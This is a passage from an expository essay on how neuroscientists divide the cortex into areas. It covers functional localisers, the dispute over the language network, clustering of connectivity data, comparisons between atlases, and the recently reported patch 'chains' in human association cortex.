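Saxe and colleagues counted a localised region as a unit of the mind only if it also showed a stable and coherent pattern of responses across many experiments. A region that did not might still serve as a landmark, so that laboratories could be sure they were discussing the same place. Researchers who had used localisers to study areas in the frontal and parietal lobes found that these areas responded during a wide range of tasks, and concluded that they were not units in this sense.

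Even for the face area, researchers disagree about the function, though they agree on the location. *Interaction between perceptual and cognitive processing well acknowledged in perceptual expertise research* describes two camps. One thinks the area specialises in faces. The other thinks it distinguishes between similar members of any category a person knows well, and cites increased selectivity there in experts on cars, birds, chess and Digimon cartoon characters.

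### Is the language network one unit?

The largest current dispute over a localised unit concerns language. The localiser compares connected language with scrambled or noisy language, and picks out areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, mostly on the left. Evelina Fedorenko, Anna Ivanova and Tamar Regev argued in 2024 that these areas form a natural kind, a category that exists in nature and not just in how people classify things. On their account, the areas are closely connected and respond to both speech and writing, but little to other demanding activities such as arithmetic. Damage to them impairs language.

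Drijvers, Small and Skipper reject this in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain* (2025). They call the method circular because researchers define the network by its response to language and then test whether the same regions are selective for language. They also say that averaging over tens of thousands of voxels with different levels of activity exaggerates the selectivity. They report that activity is spread over the whole brain when researchers look at particular kinds of sentence separately. They propose instead that sound-processing areas communicate with highly connected hubs, which coordinate a set of other regions that changes with context.

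Fedorenko and colleagues have published a reply, and Saxe and colleagues answered the charge of circularity earlier, in their defence of localisers. The localiser shows only that a region responds more strongly to sentences than to scrambled sentences. It doesn't show how the region will respond to arithmetic or music, so measuring those responses with new data is a test the region could fail. The frontal and parietal areas that responded to too many tasks failed such a test.

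Drijvers and colleagues also ask whether the language network would understand text fed into it if it were cut out and kept alive in a vat. They find this implausible and infer that the network is not a natural kind. But a part can be specialised without being able to work alone. A heart is a unit even though it can't keep anyone alive without lungs. Genon and colleagues likewise describe brain regions as relatively specialised but able to produce behaviour only by exchanging information with other regions.

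The complaint about averaging is harder to dismiss, for the reason Friston and Henson gave. A network-wide average could hide parts that do something else, as well as differences between the parts that handle language. Still, activity outside the network during a sentence isn't necessarily language processing. Someone who hears a story about a football match may picture the pitch or wonder what a player was thinking. Drijvers and colleagues would count much of this as language, which they regard as a social activity involving several senses, whereas Fedorenko and colleagues have a narrower ability in mind. So part of the disagreement is about what "language" means, which more scans won't resolve.

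The researchers also disagree about the facts. According to Drijvers and colleagues, Fedorenko and colleagues hold that no region outside the network is sensitive to linguistic variables. One well-established exception would refute that claim, but there would still be good evidence for the weaker claim that the network is far more specialised for language than the rest of the cortex.

### The general case against localisation

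Noble, Curtiss and colleagues (2024), in *The tip of the iceberg*, criticise the whole practice of assigning complex mental processes to particular areas. They give three main reasons, which they take from the philosopher Joseph McCaffrey:

- Reuse: most areas take part in several kinds of mental activity. Genon and colleagues list more than twenty functions that researchers have attributed to the hippocampus, including spatial navigation, detecting novelty and creative thinking.
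- Degeneracy: different brain systems can support the same ability, so people sometimes regain language or vision after losing tissue that served it.
- Context: what an area does depends on the situation and on the state of the network around it.

Noble and colleagues add a statistical argument, from which their title comes. The usual methods test each place separately and keep only the strongest responses. If *d* is the average size of an effect divided by its spread across people, then a study of *n* people gives roughly

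*t* = *d*√*n*.

With a threshold of *t* = 3.3, an effect of *d* = 0.8 is detectable with about 17 people, but an effect of *d* = 0.2 requires about 270. If one region responded strongly and most of the brain responded weakly, a study of 20 people would show only the strongly responding region as active. Later researchers may study only that region, which makes the function look even more localised.

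The argument shows that an area that looks inactive may be active, but not that weak responses matter for the task. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* reports recordings from 621,733 neurons in 279 areas of the mouse brain while the animals made decisions about what they saw. Activity related to an upcoming movement appeared almost everywhere, but signals about the visual stimulus appeared in the classical visual areas before spreading to other regions. The early visual response was therefore more localised than the activity related to movement.

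Noble and colleagues expect such differences. They think sensory and automatic processes have more specialised circuitry than complex ones, and they reject the idea that all parts of the brain are interchangeable. They have used localising methods themselves and credit those methods with finding important areas for movement and language. Their position is compatible with a face area or a language network, as long as no one assumes that every psychological term has its own area.

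### A map of the mouse prefrontal cortex from single neurons

Localisers begin with a function the researcher has chosen. In *A prefrontal cortex map based on single-neuron activity*, Le Merre, Heining and colleagues (2026) instead began with the activity of individual neurons. They tested whether groups of neurons with similar activity would follow the anatomical borders in the mouse prefrontal cortex, where the standard atlases disagree.

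They lowered 99 fine probes into the brains of awake mice and recorded 24,248 neurons, 52% of them in the prefrontal cortex. For the first map they used spontaneous activity, in three-second stretches before a tone sounded, and described each neuron by three numbers. One was its firing rate. Another was burstiness,

*B* = (*σ* − *μ*) / (*σ* + *μ*),

where *μ* is the average interval between the neuron's spikes and *σ* is the standard deviation of those intervals. A neuron that fires like a clock has *σ* = 0 and *B* = −1. One that fires at random has *B* near 0, and one that fires in bursts has a positive value. The third number, memory, was the correlation between each interval and the next.

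Le Merre and colleagues then analysed the neurons with wide spikes, which are probably excitatory. An algorithm arranged them on a grid so that similar neurons lay close together, and a second algorithm divided the grid into eight categories, such as slow and regular or slow and bursty. The categories were only moderately stable. About 57% of neurons stayed in the same category from one part of a recording to the next, compared with 18% expected by chance.

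To make the map, the researchers divided the anatomical subregions into 42 patches with about 200 neurons each, all from the deep layers. They worked out which categories were unusually common in each patch and grouped patches with similar profiles into modules. Because each patch lay within a single anatomical subregion, this method made it easy for the module borders to match the anatomical ones.

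One area, the infralimbic, at the bottom of the inner surface, had a uniform profile and formed a module of its own. The module next to it covered only the adjacent parts of two other areas, the prelimbic and the dorsal anterior cingulate. Other modules crossed anatomical borders or appeared in several separate places. The lateral orbital area appeared rich in slow, bursty neurons mainly because of a single patch at its lower end.

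Neurons that responded to the same thing were also spread across the anatomical borders. Those that responded to a tone were concentrated in scattered patches. To study decisions, Le Merre and colleagues used 16,148 prefrontal neurons from the brain-wide recordings, in which mice turned a wheel to centre a picture on a screen. The activity of 1,109 neurons depended on which way the mouse was about to turn the wheel. These neurons were most common in a continuous territory that covered the frontal pole and parts of four other subregions, and this territory does not appear on any anatomical map. Another 2,868 neurons responded differently to reward and to the noise that followed a mistake, and their territory only partly overlapped the first.

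No two of the activity maps matched closely overall, either. Even one patch could contain different populations of neurons. For example, the territory for choices overlapped with the one for slow, regular firing, but the neurons that signalled choices tended to be fast-firing. *Neural activity profiles reveal overlapping, intermingled subpopulations spanning area borders* (2026) reports similar mixing among 39,398 neurons in the mouse cortex for touch and movement, where the anatomical areas are better established. If cells with different roles are mixed together, no line on the surface can separate them.

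The evidence from the prefrontal study comes from the deep layers of one part of the mouse brain, and Le Merre and colleagues say they sampled some of the larger subregions too coarsely to find small modules there. That is a narrower basis than Karolinska Institutet's announcement suggests. *New brain maps challenge traditional descriptions of the brain* (2026) presents the study as a challenge to the traditional way of defining brain regions in general. The anatomical areas also kept some value, since most of them shared the slow, regular firing that distinguished the prefrontal cortex from the thalamus and hippocampus. But a thesis from the same laboratory, Jung's *Mapping the prefrontal cortex* (2025), supports the finding about borders with a second kind of evidence. Jung traced the fibres that leave the prefrontal cortex and found that their origins did not follow the anatomical borders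 either.

Le Merre and colleagues think that connections explain the activity better than cell structure does. Another group had traced the fibres of single neurons and ranked patches of the prefrontal cortex in a hierarchy by their inputs and outputs. Higher-ranked patches had more neurons that signalled choices. The correlation was 0.48, so rank accounts for a little under a quarter of the variation between patches. Responses to tones and rewards showed no such relationship. The wiring may well shape some of the activity, but a correlation can't establish that.

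## What do maps based on connections pick out, and how many parts do they find?

There is experimental as well as correlational evidence that connections shape what a piece of cortex does. *Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation of the human cortex* (Cloutman and Lambon Ralph, 2012) describes experiments in which Mriganka Sur and colleagues redirected fibres from the eyes of ferrets into the relay station that normally passes sound to the cortex. The auditory cortex then received visual signals, and its neurons came to respond to them much as neurons in V1 do. The relay station kept its normal cell structure. If inputs have that much influence, places with similar connections probably do similar work, and researchers can look for the parts of the cortex by grouping such places.

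### Fibres and correlations

Some of these maps use nerve fibres, which researchers trace in living people with diffusion imaging. Water moves at random through the brain, but more easily along a bundle of fibres than across it. A scanner measures how far the water spreads in many directions, and a computer takes the direction of greatest spread in each voxel as the direction of the fibres there. A tractography program then follows these directions from voxel to voxel, starting at a chosen point. Simple programs draw a single path. Because the estimated directions may be wrong, probabilistic programs trace many paths, varying the directions slightly each time, and count how often the paths reach each of the other parts of the brain.

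Tractography goes wrong most easily where fibres cross or touch inside one voxel, since a single direction can't describe them both. It also can't show which way signals travel along a fibre, or whether a connection is direct. Arslan, Ktena and colleagues (2017), in *Human Brain Mapping*, add that large bundles tend to obscure small ones, and that the traced paths tend to end on the crests of the folds. Borders based on fibres can therefore follow the folding of the cortex for reasons unrelated to its wiring.

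Other maps use functional connectivity, the correlation over time between activity at two places. Researchers usually measure it while people lie in an fMRI scanner and look at a cross. It can link places that tractography fails to connect, but activity in two regions can also rise and fall together because a third region drives both. Head movement, breathing and heartbeat also add correlations. The fMRI signal changes over seconds, so it misses faster patterns.

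### From connection profiles to parcels

With either kind of data, the procedure has four steps.

1. Build a profile for each point. The researcher fills in a table **A**, with a row for every point to be divided and a column for every place it might connect to. In a functional map, the entry *A*ᵢₖ is the correlation over time between point *i* and place *k*. In a fibre map, it records whether, or how often, paths from *i* reach *k*. Row *i* is the connection profile of point *i*.
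2. Compare the profiles. A second table, **B**, holds the correlation between every pair of rows: *B*ᵢⱼ = corr(row *i*, row *j*). Two points can be very similar without any connection between them, as long as they connect to the same places.
3. Divide the points. Clustering methods put points with similar profiles in the same group. Border detection instead compares each point with its neighbours and draws a line where the profile changes most.
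4. Choose the number of parts.

The most common clustering method is *k*-means. The researcher picks a number of groups, *k*, and the program looks for the grouping that makes

Σᵢ ‖**a**ᵢ − **m**ᵢ‖²

as small as possible, where **a**ᵢ is the profile of point *i* and **m**ᵢ is the average profile of its group. This error can't be used to choose *k*. The best achievable error never goes up when *k* does, and it reaches zero when every point is a parcel by itself.

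A small invented example shows what the choice involves. Six points lie in a row along the cortex, and their profiles have these similarities:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **2** | 0.9 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **3** | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **4** | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **5** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
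| **6** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |

Points 5 and 6 clearly form a separate parcel. Points 1 to 4 could form one parcel or two, with 1 and 2 in one and 3 and 4 in the other.

One way to decide is by homogeneity, the average similarity between points in the same parcel. Weighted by parcel size, it is 0.81 for the map with two parcels and 0.90 for the map with three, so it favours three. But smaller parcels are nearly always more homogeneous, and for this reason many researchers also use the silhouette coefficient,

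*s*ᵢ = (*b*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ) / max(*a*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ).

Here *a*ᵢ is the average distance from point *i* to the other points in its parcel, *b*ᵢ is its average distance to the points in the nearest other parcel, and distance is one minus similarity. With two parcels, point 1 has *a* = 0.23 and *b* = 0.9, which gives *s* = 0.74. With three, it has *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3, which gives *s* = 0.67. The average silhouette over all six points is 0.79 for two parcels and 0.74 for three, so two is the better choice by this measure.

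A small change in the measurements could also reverse this result. If a second scan gave 0.6 wherever the table has 0.7, three parcels would have the higher silhouette score, by 0.80 to 0.74. Border detection is similarly sensitive to the choice of threshold. The profile changes by 0.3 between points 2 and 3 and by 0.9 between points 4 and 5, so a threshold of 0.5 gives one border and a threshold of 0.2 gives two. Both maps describe the table correctly, and they differ only in how large a change must be to count as a border.

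### The border between SMA and pre-SMA

Connection-based mapping became established in the human cortex through its success with two areas that help plan movements, the supplementary motor area (SMA) and the pre-SMA just in front of it. Both lie on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. In macaques they differ in cell structure, activity and connections. In humans no fold marks the border between them, and anatomists who studied the region's cells disagreed about whether it contained two areas or three.

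Johansen-Berg, Behrens and colleagues (2004), in *Changes in connectivity profiles define functionally distinct regions*, looked for the border in nine people. They traced fibres from every voxel in a slice of the region, recorded which parts of the brain the paths reached, and calculated the similarity table **B**. Then they rearranged its rows and columns to make

Σᵢⱼ *B*ᵢⱼ(*i* − *j*)²

as small as possible, which puts voxels with similar connections next to each other. If the voxels fall into groups, the groups appear as blocks along the table's diagonal. This is a useful safeguard. If connections changed evenly from one end of the region to the other, *k*-means would still return as many clusters as the researcher asked for, but the rearranged table would show a smooth band instead of blocks. Johansen-Berg and colleagues found blocks in all nine people, and the front and back groups met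 close to where anatomists expected the border.

They then compared the clusters with brain activity in the same people. Earlier studies had found that tapping the fingers activates the SMA and that counting backwards in threes activates the pre-SMA. An investigator who had not seen the activity results picked out the clusters. The centre of the rear cluster lay a median of 2.2 mm from the centre of the tapping activity and 8.0 mm from that of the counting activity. For the front cluster, the median distances were 9.1 mm from tapping and 3.1 mm from counting. In every person, each cluster was closer to the activity from its expected task. The fibre tracing also showed that, as in macaques, the rear cluster connected to the movement strip and the spinal cord, and the front one to the prefrontal cortex.

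This comparison with activity was an easier test than it looks. Johansen-Berg and colleagues included only voxels that one of the two tasks had activated, so almost any cut across the middle of that territory would have matched the activity fairly well. Their analysis of whole slices is better evidence for the border because it used no activity data. The later paper *Cytoarchitecture, probability maps, and functions* also supports the border. It maps the two areas by their cells and reports that they tend to be active together with different regions, the SMA with the movement strip and the pre-SMA with lower frontal and rear parietal cortex.

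The number of parts was less certain than the border. Johansen-Berg and colleagues identified the clusters by eye and left doubtful voxels unassigned. In the comparison with activity, seven of the nine people had two clusters, and the other two people had a small third cluster between the main ones. The researchers wrote that an objective way to set the number would be desirable, and would matter more once people applied the method to larger stretches of cortex.

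### Seven networks or a thousand parcels

In 2011 Thomas Yeo and colleagues clustered the whole cortex by its functional connectivity, using scans of 1,000 people. They found that more than one number of clusters gave stable results, and published a map with 7 networks and another with 17. Most of the networks consist of several patches far apart. Arslan and colleagues needed parcels that were each in one piece, so they separated the patches in the 17-network map, dropped the very small ones, and ended up with 96 parcels. Whether the map has 17 parts or 96 depends on whether a part may be scattered over the cortex.

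In 2018, Alexander Schaefer, Yeo and others published an atlas made by combining clustering with border detection. It comes in versions with 100 to 1,000 parcels, in steps of 100, and users choose the version that suits their analysis. The number of parcels is therefore a setting, like the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, so the 400-parcel version is not evidence that the cortex has 400 areas.

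Constable (2026), in *Structure–function relationships across scales*, reports that most human atlases have between 100 and 400 regions, though some have as many as 5,000. Smaller regions are more uniform inside but harder to match from one person to the next, and Constable sees 200 to 400 as the best balance for many fMRI studies. That range depends on the scanner and on how much people differ, so a better way of aligning brains could raise it without any change in the cortex.

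The clustering method affects how maps with different numbers of parcels relate to each other. Hierarchical clustering starts with single points and merges the most similar groups step by step, so a map with 200 parcels is always a subdivision of the map with 100. *K*-means clusters the data from scratch for each number of parcels, so a border on the coarser map may be missing from the finer one.

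### Which method gives the best map?

Arslan and colleagues compared 10 methods for dividing individual brains and 24 for dividing the average brain of a group. They used two sets of 100 people, one mainly for making maps and the other for testing the group maps. They made maps with 50 to 500 parcels where the method allowed it. They included atlases based on the folds of the cortex. For comparison, they made random maps and "geometric" maps, which divide the cortex by position alone.

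To measure reproducibility, they mapped each person twice, from scans on different days, and calculated how much the matching parcels *X* and *Y* overlapped:

Dice = 2|*X* ∩ *Y*| / (|*X*| + |*Y*|).

Two parcels of 100 points that share 80 of them score 0.8. The geometric maps scored near the top for reproducibility, as did normalised cuts, a clustering method that favours parcels of similar size. A geometric map is reproducible because the program receives the same coordinates each time. High reproducibility therefore shows that a procedure is reliable, but it isn't evidence that the borders exist in the brain.

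*K*-means was best at grouping points with similar connections, as measured by both homogeneity and the silhouette. In individual brains, its parcels also agreed best with activity in 86 comparisons from seven tasks. This provides some outside evidence, because the maps came from people at rest. But its reproducibility was poor and fell quickly as the number of parcels rose, and its parcels overlapped relatively little with Brodmann's areas and with heavily myelinated cortex. The atlases based on folds did worst on connections and task activity, yet matched Brodmann's areas well. Arslan and colleagues warn that their method may have caused part of this match, because they used the folds to position Brodmann's areas on each brain.

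A map could do well on one measure and badly on another even when both concerned the same connections. Arslan and colleagues rotated each group map over the cortex 1,000 times, which keeps the sizes and arrangement of the parcels but moves the borders to arbitrary places. A 333-parcel map that Evan Gordon and colleagues made by border detection was no more homogeneous than its rotated copies. (The test somewhat disadvantaged group maps in general, because Arslan and colleagues aligned people's brains by their folds, and alignment by activity works better.) Yet Gordon's map was one of the two best published maps by the silhouette, and it agreed well with the myelin. No method was best on every measure, and Arslan and colleagues recommend choosing one according to the task.

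The choice of map made little difference to prediction. Arslan and colleagues trained a program to distinguish men from women using the functional connectivity between parcels. Most methods gave better than 60% accuracy with fewer than 150 parcels and better than 70% with more, where guessing would give about 50%. Two maps tied for the top score of 86%, one a 350-parcel map from hierarchical clustering and the other a 360-parcel map that Matthew Glasser and colleagues had built from several kinds of evidence. An atlas drawn entirely from anatomical landmarks did about as well as maps fitted to the connections. Arslan and colleagues suggest that any available map will do for simple network studies of healthy people.

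Constable reaches a similar conclusion about models that predict behaviour from connectivity, and explains why the choice of atlas has so little effect on many of them. These models select the connections most closely related to the behaviour, often more than 1,000, and add them up into a single score for each person. Moving a border changes many of the connections slightly, but the sum stays nearly the same. Models that use all 35,000 to 70,000 connections between parcels don't seem sensitive to the atlas either. So a map can be useful for prediction even if its borders are in the wrong places, and a good prediction is weak evidence for one map over another.

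### Does the map change with the task?

Most of these maps come from people at rest, and researchers then use them to study people performing tasks. Salehi and colleagues (2020) challenged this practice in *There is no single functional atlas even for a single individual*, finding that the parcels in one person's functional map change with the person's task. According to Constable, who worked on the study, the changes are regular enough to identify the task from the map, even when the map has 5,000 parcels.

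In clustering, a small change in one region can shift the groups everywhere else, so critics suspected that the algorithm was turning a modest effect of the task into a new map. Constable replies that connections also change inside parcels when researchers keep the borders fixed, and that these changes are also enough to identify the task. This is good evidence that the algorithm didn't invent the effect, but weaker evidence that the borders themselves move. Activity in V1, for example, depends on what a person is looking at, but researchers don't redraw V1 for each picture. Constable would say that V1 is an anatomical unit, and that a functional unit is whatever set of neurons acts together under given conditions. Units do change with the task under that definition, but much of that conclusion follows from the definition itself.

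Other studies found much more stability. *Functional Brain Networks Are Dominated by Stable Group and Individual Factors* (Gratton, Laumann and colleagues, 2018) measured how much functional networks vary between people, days and tasks. Shared features and features particular to each person accounted for most of the pattern, and the task accounted for much less. *Functional System and Areal Organization of a Highly Sampled Individual Human Brain* (2015) followed one person for more than a year. With enough scans, it produced a reproducible map of that person's cortex, and the parcels corresponded to the places that tasks activated in the same person.

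These findings are compatible with those of Salehi and colleagues, because a program can identify a task from small but consistent differences. *Individual connectivity-based parcellations reflect functional properties of human auditory cortex* reports both effects in the same people. A map made while someone listened to speech was more like that person's resting map than like other people's maps from the same kind of task. But in nearly every comparison, two resting maps of one person were more alike than a resting map and a task map. Each person seems to have a fairly stable layout that a task changes somewhat.

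How much this matters depends on the researcher's question. *General anaesthesia decreases the uniqueness of brain functional connectivity* used Schaefer's atlas, which comes from people who were awake, to study people under anaesthesia. To check that the atlas had not produced the result, the researchers repeated the analysis with an atlas based on anatomical landmarks, which anaesthesia can't move, and the result held. This strengthens their conclusion about uniqueness, but it doesn't show whether Schaefer's parcels are still the right ones for an anaesthetised brain.

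## Are the disagreements between brain maps errors, or do the maps describe different things?

There are three likely explanations for the disagreements between brain maps, and they differ over what better data should do.

- Poor data: there is one correct map, and noise, small samples or badly aligned brains have distorted the published ones. As the data improve, the maps should come together.
- Different scales: one map has larger parts than the other, as a map of countries has larger parts than a map of provinces. The maps will never be identical, but with good data every small part should lie inside a single large one.
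- Cross-cutting divisions: the maps group the same tissue by different properties, much as a library could sort its books by subject or by language. Neither map is a finer version of the other, and better data will only make the mismatch clearer.

More than one explanation can be right, for example if two maps nest in one lobe and cross-cut in another.

### Twelve patches in a row

Suppose a strip of cortex has twelve patches. Map A divides it into a left half and a right half. Map C splits each half into two groups of three. Map B puts the odd-numbered patches in one group and the even-numbered patches in the other, so each group is spread along the whole strip.

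| Patch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Map A** | a | a | a | a | a | a | b | b | b | b | b | b |
| **Map C** | p | p | p | q | q | q | r | r | r | s | s | s |
| **Map B** | x | y | x | y | x | y | x | y | x | y | x | y |

A common measure of agreement, the adjusted Rand index, counts pairs of patches:

index = (*n* − *E*) / (*M* − *E*)

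Here *n* is the number of pairs that both maps put in the same group. *E* is the *n* expected by chance, which is the number of pairs grouped together on one map times the number grouped together on the other, divided by the number of all pairs. *M* is the average number of pairs grouped together on each map. The index is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

Twelve patches make 66 pairs. Maps A and B each group 30 of them together, and map C groups 12. All 12 of map C's pairs are also together on map A, so for A and C, *n* = 12, *E* = 30 × 12 / 66 = 5.45 and *M* = (30 + 12) / 2 = 21:

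(12 − 5.45) / (21 − 5.45) = 0.42.

For A and B, each half of the strip contains three odd and three even patches. That makes four groups of three, with three pairs in each, so *n* is 12 again. But now *E* = 30 × 30 / 66 = 13.64 and *M* = 30:

(12 − 13.64) / (30 − 13.64) = −0.10.

The nested maps agree moderately, and the cross-cutting maps agree slightly less than chance would predict.

But the index alone doesn't show why two maps disagree. Suppose another laboratory redraws map A from noisy data and puts the border after patch 4 instead of patch 6. The index for the two versions is 0.40, almost the same as for A and C. To tell a misplaced border from a finer map, one has to measure how much of each part of one map lies inside a single part of the other, and then do the same in the other direction. Every part of C lies entirely inside one half of A, but only 50% of each half of A lies inside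 any one part of C. For A and B, the figure is 50% in both directions. With the misplaced border, at least two thirds of every part lies inside a single part of the other map.

### Laying real maps over each other

Neuroimagers call the practical version of this the brain atlas concordance problem. A comparison of eight labelling schemes on the left side of a single brain measured overlap in both directions, as a percentage of each region. Two popular atlases both had a region with "superior temporal" in its name. About 33% of the first atlas's region lay inside the second's, and another 36% lay inside the next fold down, the middle temporal gyrus. In the other direction, 71% of the second atlas's region lay inside the first's. On average, a region from one scheme overlapped about five regions of another, and some pairs of schemes agreed no better than chance.

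These figures should worry anyone who combines brain-imaging studies by region name, but they don't favour either explanation, that the maps contain errors or that they describe different things. Most of the schemes were based on the brain's folds rather than its cells or activity, and the comparison deliberately didn't separate alignment errors from differences in how regions were defined. The regions that matched best were mostly large structures below the cortex, such as the thalamus, which have clearer borders.

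In *Parcellation of the primary cerebral cortices based on local connectivity profiles*, Li, Song and colleagues (2015) compared divisions based on fibre connections with divisions based on cell structure. They took the outlines of the primary motor, touch and auditory areas from an atlas of cell structure, then divided each area by tracing fibres in 20 people. In the left hemisphere, their two motor parts overlapped about 79% with the atlas's front and back parts, 4a and 4p. Their three auditory parts overlapped about 82% with the atlas's three, but the overlap in the touch area was only about 54%.

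The low figure is the most informative. If two maps each split the same area in half, with the dividing lines at right angles, their halves would overlap by 50%. The maps of the touch area roughly fit this pattern. The areas on the cell map, 3a and 3b, are long strips that lie side by side along the central sulcus. The fibre-based parts lie end to end, one nearer the middle of the brain and one nearer its side. The two maps look more like maps A and B than like a map and a badly drawn copy of it.

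The 79% agreement in the motor area is weaker evidence than it seems, because Li and colleagues took both the outline and the number of parts from the cell map. Only the position of the border between the two parts could differ. They also divided the area in two by its resting activity and got nearly the same result as with fibres. The 2023 study that found six regions in each movement strip also used functional connectivity, but Li and colleagues couldn't have found six because they had set the number at two in advance.

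Nieuwenhuys and Glasser compared two maps of the whole cortex, a reconstruction of the Vogt school's myelin map and a map that Glasser and colleagues had built from several kinds of brain scan. Both have 180 areas in each hemisphere, but the equal totals are not evidence that the areas are the same. The researchers had no usable digital version of the myelin map, so together they looked for matches by eye. They relied mainly on the areas' relative positions, and sometimes on folds and myelin content.

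They found 61 matches. Of these, 33 paired one area with one area, covering 18% of the areas on each map. Another 25 paired one area with a set of areas, as the different-scales explanation predicts, and the last three paired a set with a set. The temporal lobe had only two matches. In Brodmann's area 19, only one of the myelin map's 17 areas matched a single area among the 13 on the scan-based map.

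Nieuwenhuys and Glasser think that better data would produce more matches, and they hope for a single standard map. Besides the small samples and distorted slices of the classical studies, they mention drawings that stretched parts of the cortex to show what lay inside the folds. One mismatch looks like an old mistake. Scans show a large, heavily myelinated spot near the groove between the parietal and occipital lobes that is missing from the classical maps. The anatomists worked lobe by lobe and may not have studied the groove closely because it lay at the edge of the areas they were mapping. But matching by eye gives no estimate of how many matches would occur by chance. Two unrelated maps with 180 areas each would probably yield some, and a failure to find a match could have any of the three causes.

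Better data have settled some older disputes, in which the maps disagreed partly because some of them were wrong. Anatomists long disagreed about whether few or many visual areas surround V1 in mice. According to Van Essen and Glasser, tracers, optical imaging and recordings from neurons have shown that there are many. In monkeys, researchers once thought that a third ring of cortex surrounded V1 and V2, but from the 1970s they replaced this ring on their maps with a mosaic of smaller areas.

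But even where the data are good, no species has a single atlas that everyone accepts. Researchers have traced fibres and stained cells in macaques far more thoroughly than they can in people, yet Constable reports that at least six macaque atlases remain in common use.

### Chains of patches in the human cortex

If poor data explain the disagreements, much better data should make the maps converge. *Parallel processing chains span cytoarchitectures to organize association cortex* (Gordon, Rajesh and colleagues, April 2026) came close to a proper test of this. Functional maps had previously matched cell maps reasonably well only in the primary sensory and motor areas, and worst in the frontal lobe. The researchers had blamed the limits of brain imaging and expected the maps to converge.

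The study used precision functional mapping, which involves scanning each person for hours and analysing each brain separately. The collection contained 48 such data sets with about 161 hours of scanning, and the main analysis covered 27 people. The data for one 21-year-old woman included almost eight hours of scans at rest.

The researchers picked a point on the cortex and kept the 5% of the cortex with the strongest functional connectivity to it. In much of the association cortex, which lies outside the primary sensory and motor areas, this 5% formed a series of small, separate patches, which they call a chain. A nearby starting point often belonged to a different chain, whose patches lay between those of the first. On average, a person had about 137 chains with 3.4 patches each. A patch covered about 1.8 cm², and the patches of a chain lay about 39 mm apart along the folded surface. Chains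 filled roughly 63% of the frontal cortex.

To see where chains were common, Gordon and colleagues compared the map from every starting point with a set of chain-like templates and recorded how well it fitted. Because a template search can exaggerate the pattern it is designed to find, they also used a template-free measure of how patchy each map was. They describe the two results as almost identical, but the correlation between them was modest, at about 0.3 in magnitude. More convincingly, a clustering program recovered the same chains without templates, and the chains reappeared when the researchers split a person's scans into quarters.

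The chains also matched some activity during tasks. In eight other people, the researchers started from the face-selective patch that is probably the fusiform face area. In seven of them, this patch was more strongly connected to the other face-selective patches than to patches rotated to random positions. Chains in the frontal lobe overlapped with activity during pain.

Most chains disappeared when Gordon and colleagues averaged people's data before looking for them. The average of 1,015 people had similar broad patterns of connectivity but no distinct patches. Averaging blurs neighbouring regions together when their positions vary between people, as Saxe and colleagues had argued about localisers. When Gordon and colleagues instead scored each person separately and then averaged the scores, the results from two large collections of scans closely matched those from the precisely scanned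 group, with correlations of 0.83 for the 1,015 adults and 0.78 for 3,928 young people. So at least some of the earlier agreement between functional and cell maps may have come from blurring, which turns small patches into regions about as wide as a cortical area.

### Do the chains nest in the cell map or cut across it?

For the comparison with cell structure, Gordon and colleagues used an atlas of 140 areas that covers 77% of the cortex. Each area contained 2.5 patches on average. About 64.5% of a typical patch lay within one area, a larger share than when the researchers rotated the areas to random positions. Single patches therefore show some tendency to nest. But in 79.4% of chains, every patch lay in a different area. Map B has the same two properties, since each odd patch lies inside one half of map A but the odd patches as a group are split between both halves.

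The 79.4% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because patches 39 mm apart will usually land in different areas wherever the borders run. If 140 areas share 77% of a cortex of 920 cm², each covers about 5 cm², so a square one would be a little over 2 cm wide. The comparison with rotated borders is more useful. The real borders separated the patches of a chain more often than the rotated ones did, and the difference was statistically clear.

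Poor data could still explain part of the mismatch. The borders based on cell structure came from other people's brains, because no one can stain the cortex of a living volunteer, and Gordon and colleagues accept that the patches could therefore never fit them perfectly. Misplaced borders would make a patch appear to straddle two areas, but they can't explain the chains, because they would not split a continuous region into several patches 39 mm apart.

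The researchers concluded that precise mapping "did not resolve the mismatch" between function and cell structure "but instead deepened it". We would expect this if the two divisions cut across each other. The finding is more convincing because the researchers had predicted the opposite.

They propose that an area's cells suit it to a type of operation, while a chain applies several operations in turn to one kind of information. They compare this to a factory where two assembly lines share machinery, one making plastic toys and the other plastic cutlery. One could correctly divide the factory by machine or by product. On this account, neighbouring patches in the same area perform similar operations on different kinds of information, while distant patches in the same chain process one kind of information in different ways.

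Some of the evidence fits the factory model. The closer together two patches of a chain were, the stronger their connection, as expected if signals pass from each patch to the next. On the inner surface of the frontal lobe, slow fluctuations reached the patches in a consistent order in three of the four chains tested with very fast scans. Chains were absent in newborns, much weaker in an 11-month-old than in adults, and nearly adult in a nine-year-old, which suggests that experience may divide areas that start out more uniform. But nobody has yet shown that neighbouring patches in the frontal cortex perform the same operation. The preprint's claim, in a heading, that human cortex is organised functionally "by chains, not areas" goes further than the factory model, in which the machines matter as much as the products.

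### The movement strip again

The movement strip is the main exception to this pattern. Few chains had more than one patch in the same cell-based area, and most of those that did were in the strip. The strip's three in-between regions form a chain that lies entirely in area 4. Gordon and colleagues suggest that the strip may be unusual, or that area 4 may contain divisions that anatomists have not recognised. The myelin content of area 4 does vary along its length.

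The Vogt school's map gives the second idea some support. After their corrections, Nieuwenhuys and Glasser match four of its areas to the single area 4 on the scan-based map. This doesn't establish that the myelin borders follow the six functional regions, which would require measuring both in the same brains.

The explanation that applies to the strip depends on which maps one compares. The six functional regions divide area 4 more finely, so those two maps differ in scale. But the six regions cut across 4a and 4p. A parcel that joined the hand's movement and touch regions would also cut across the cell-based areas, which run along the central sulcus.

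### Should areas be at the centre of neuroscience?

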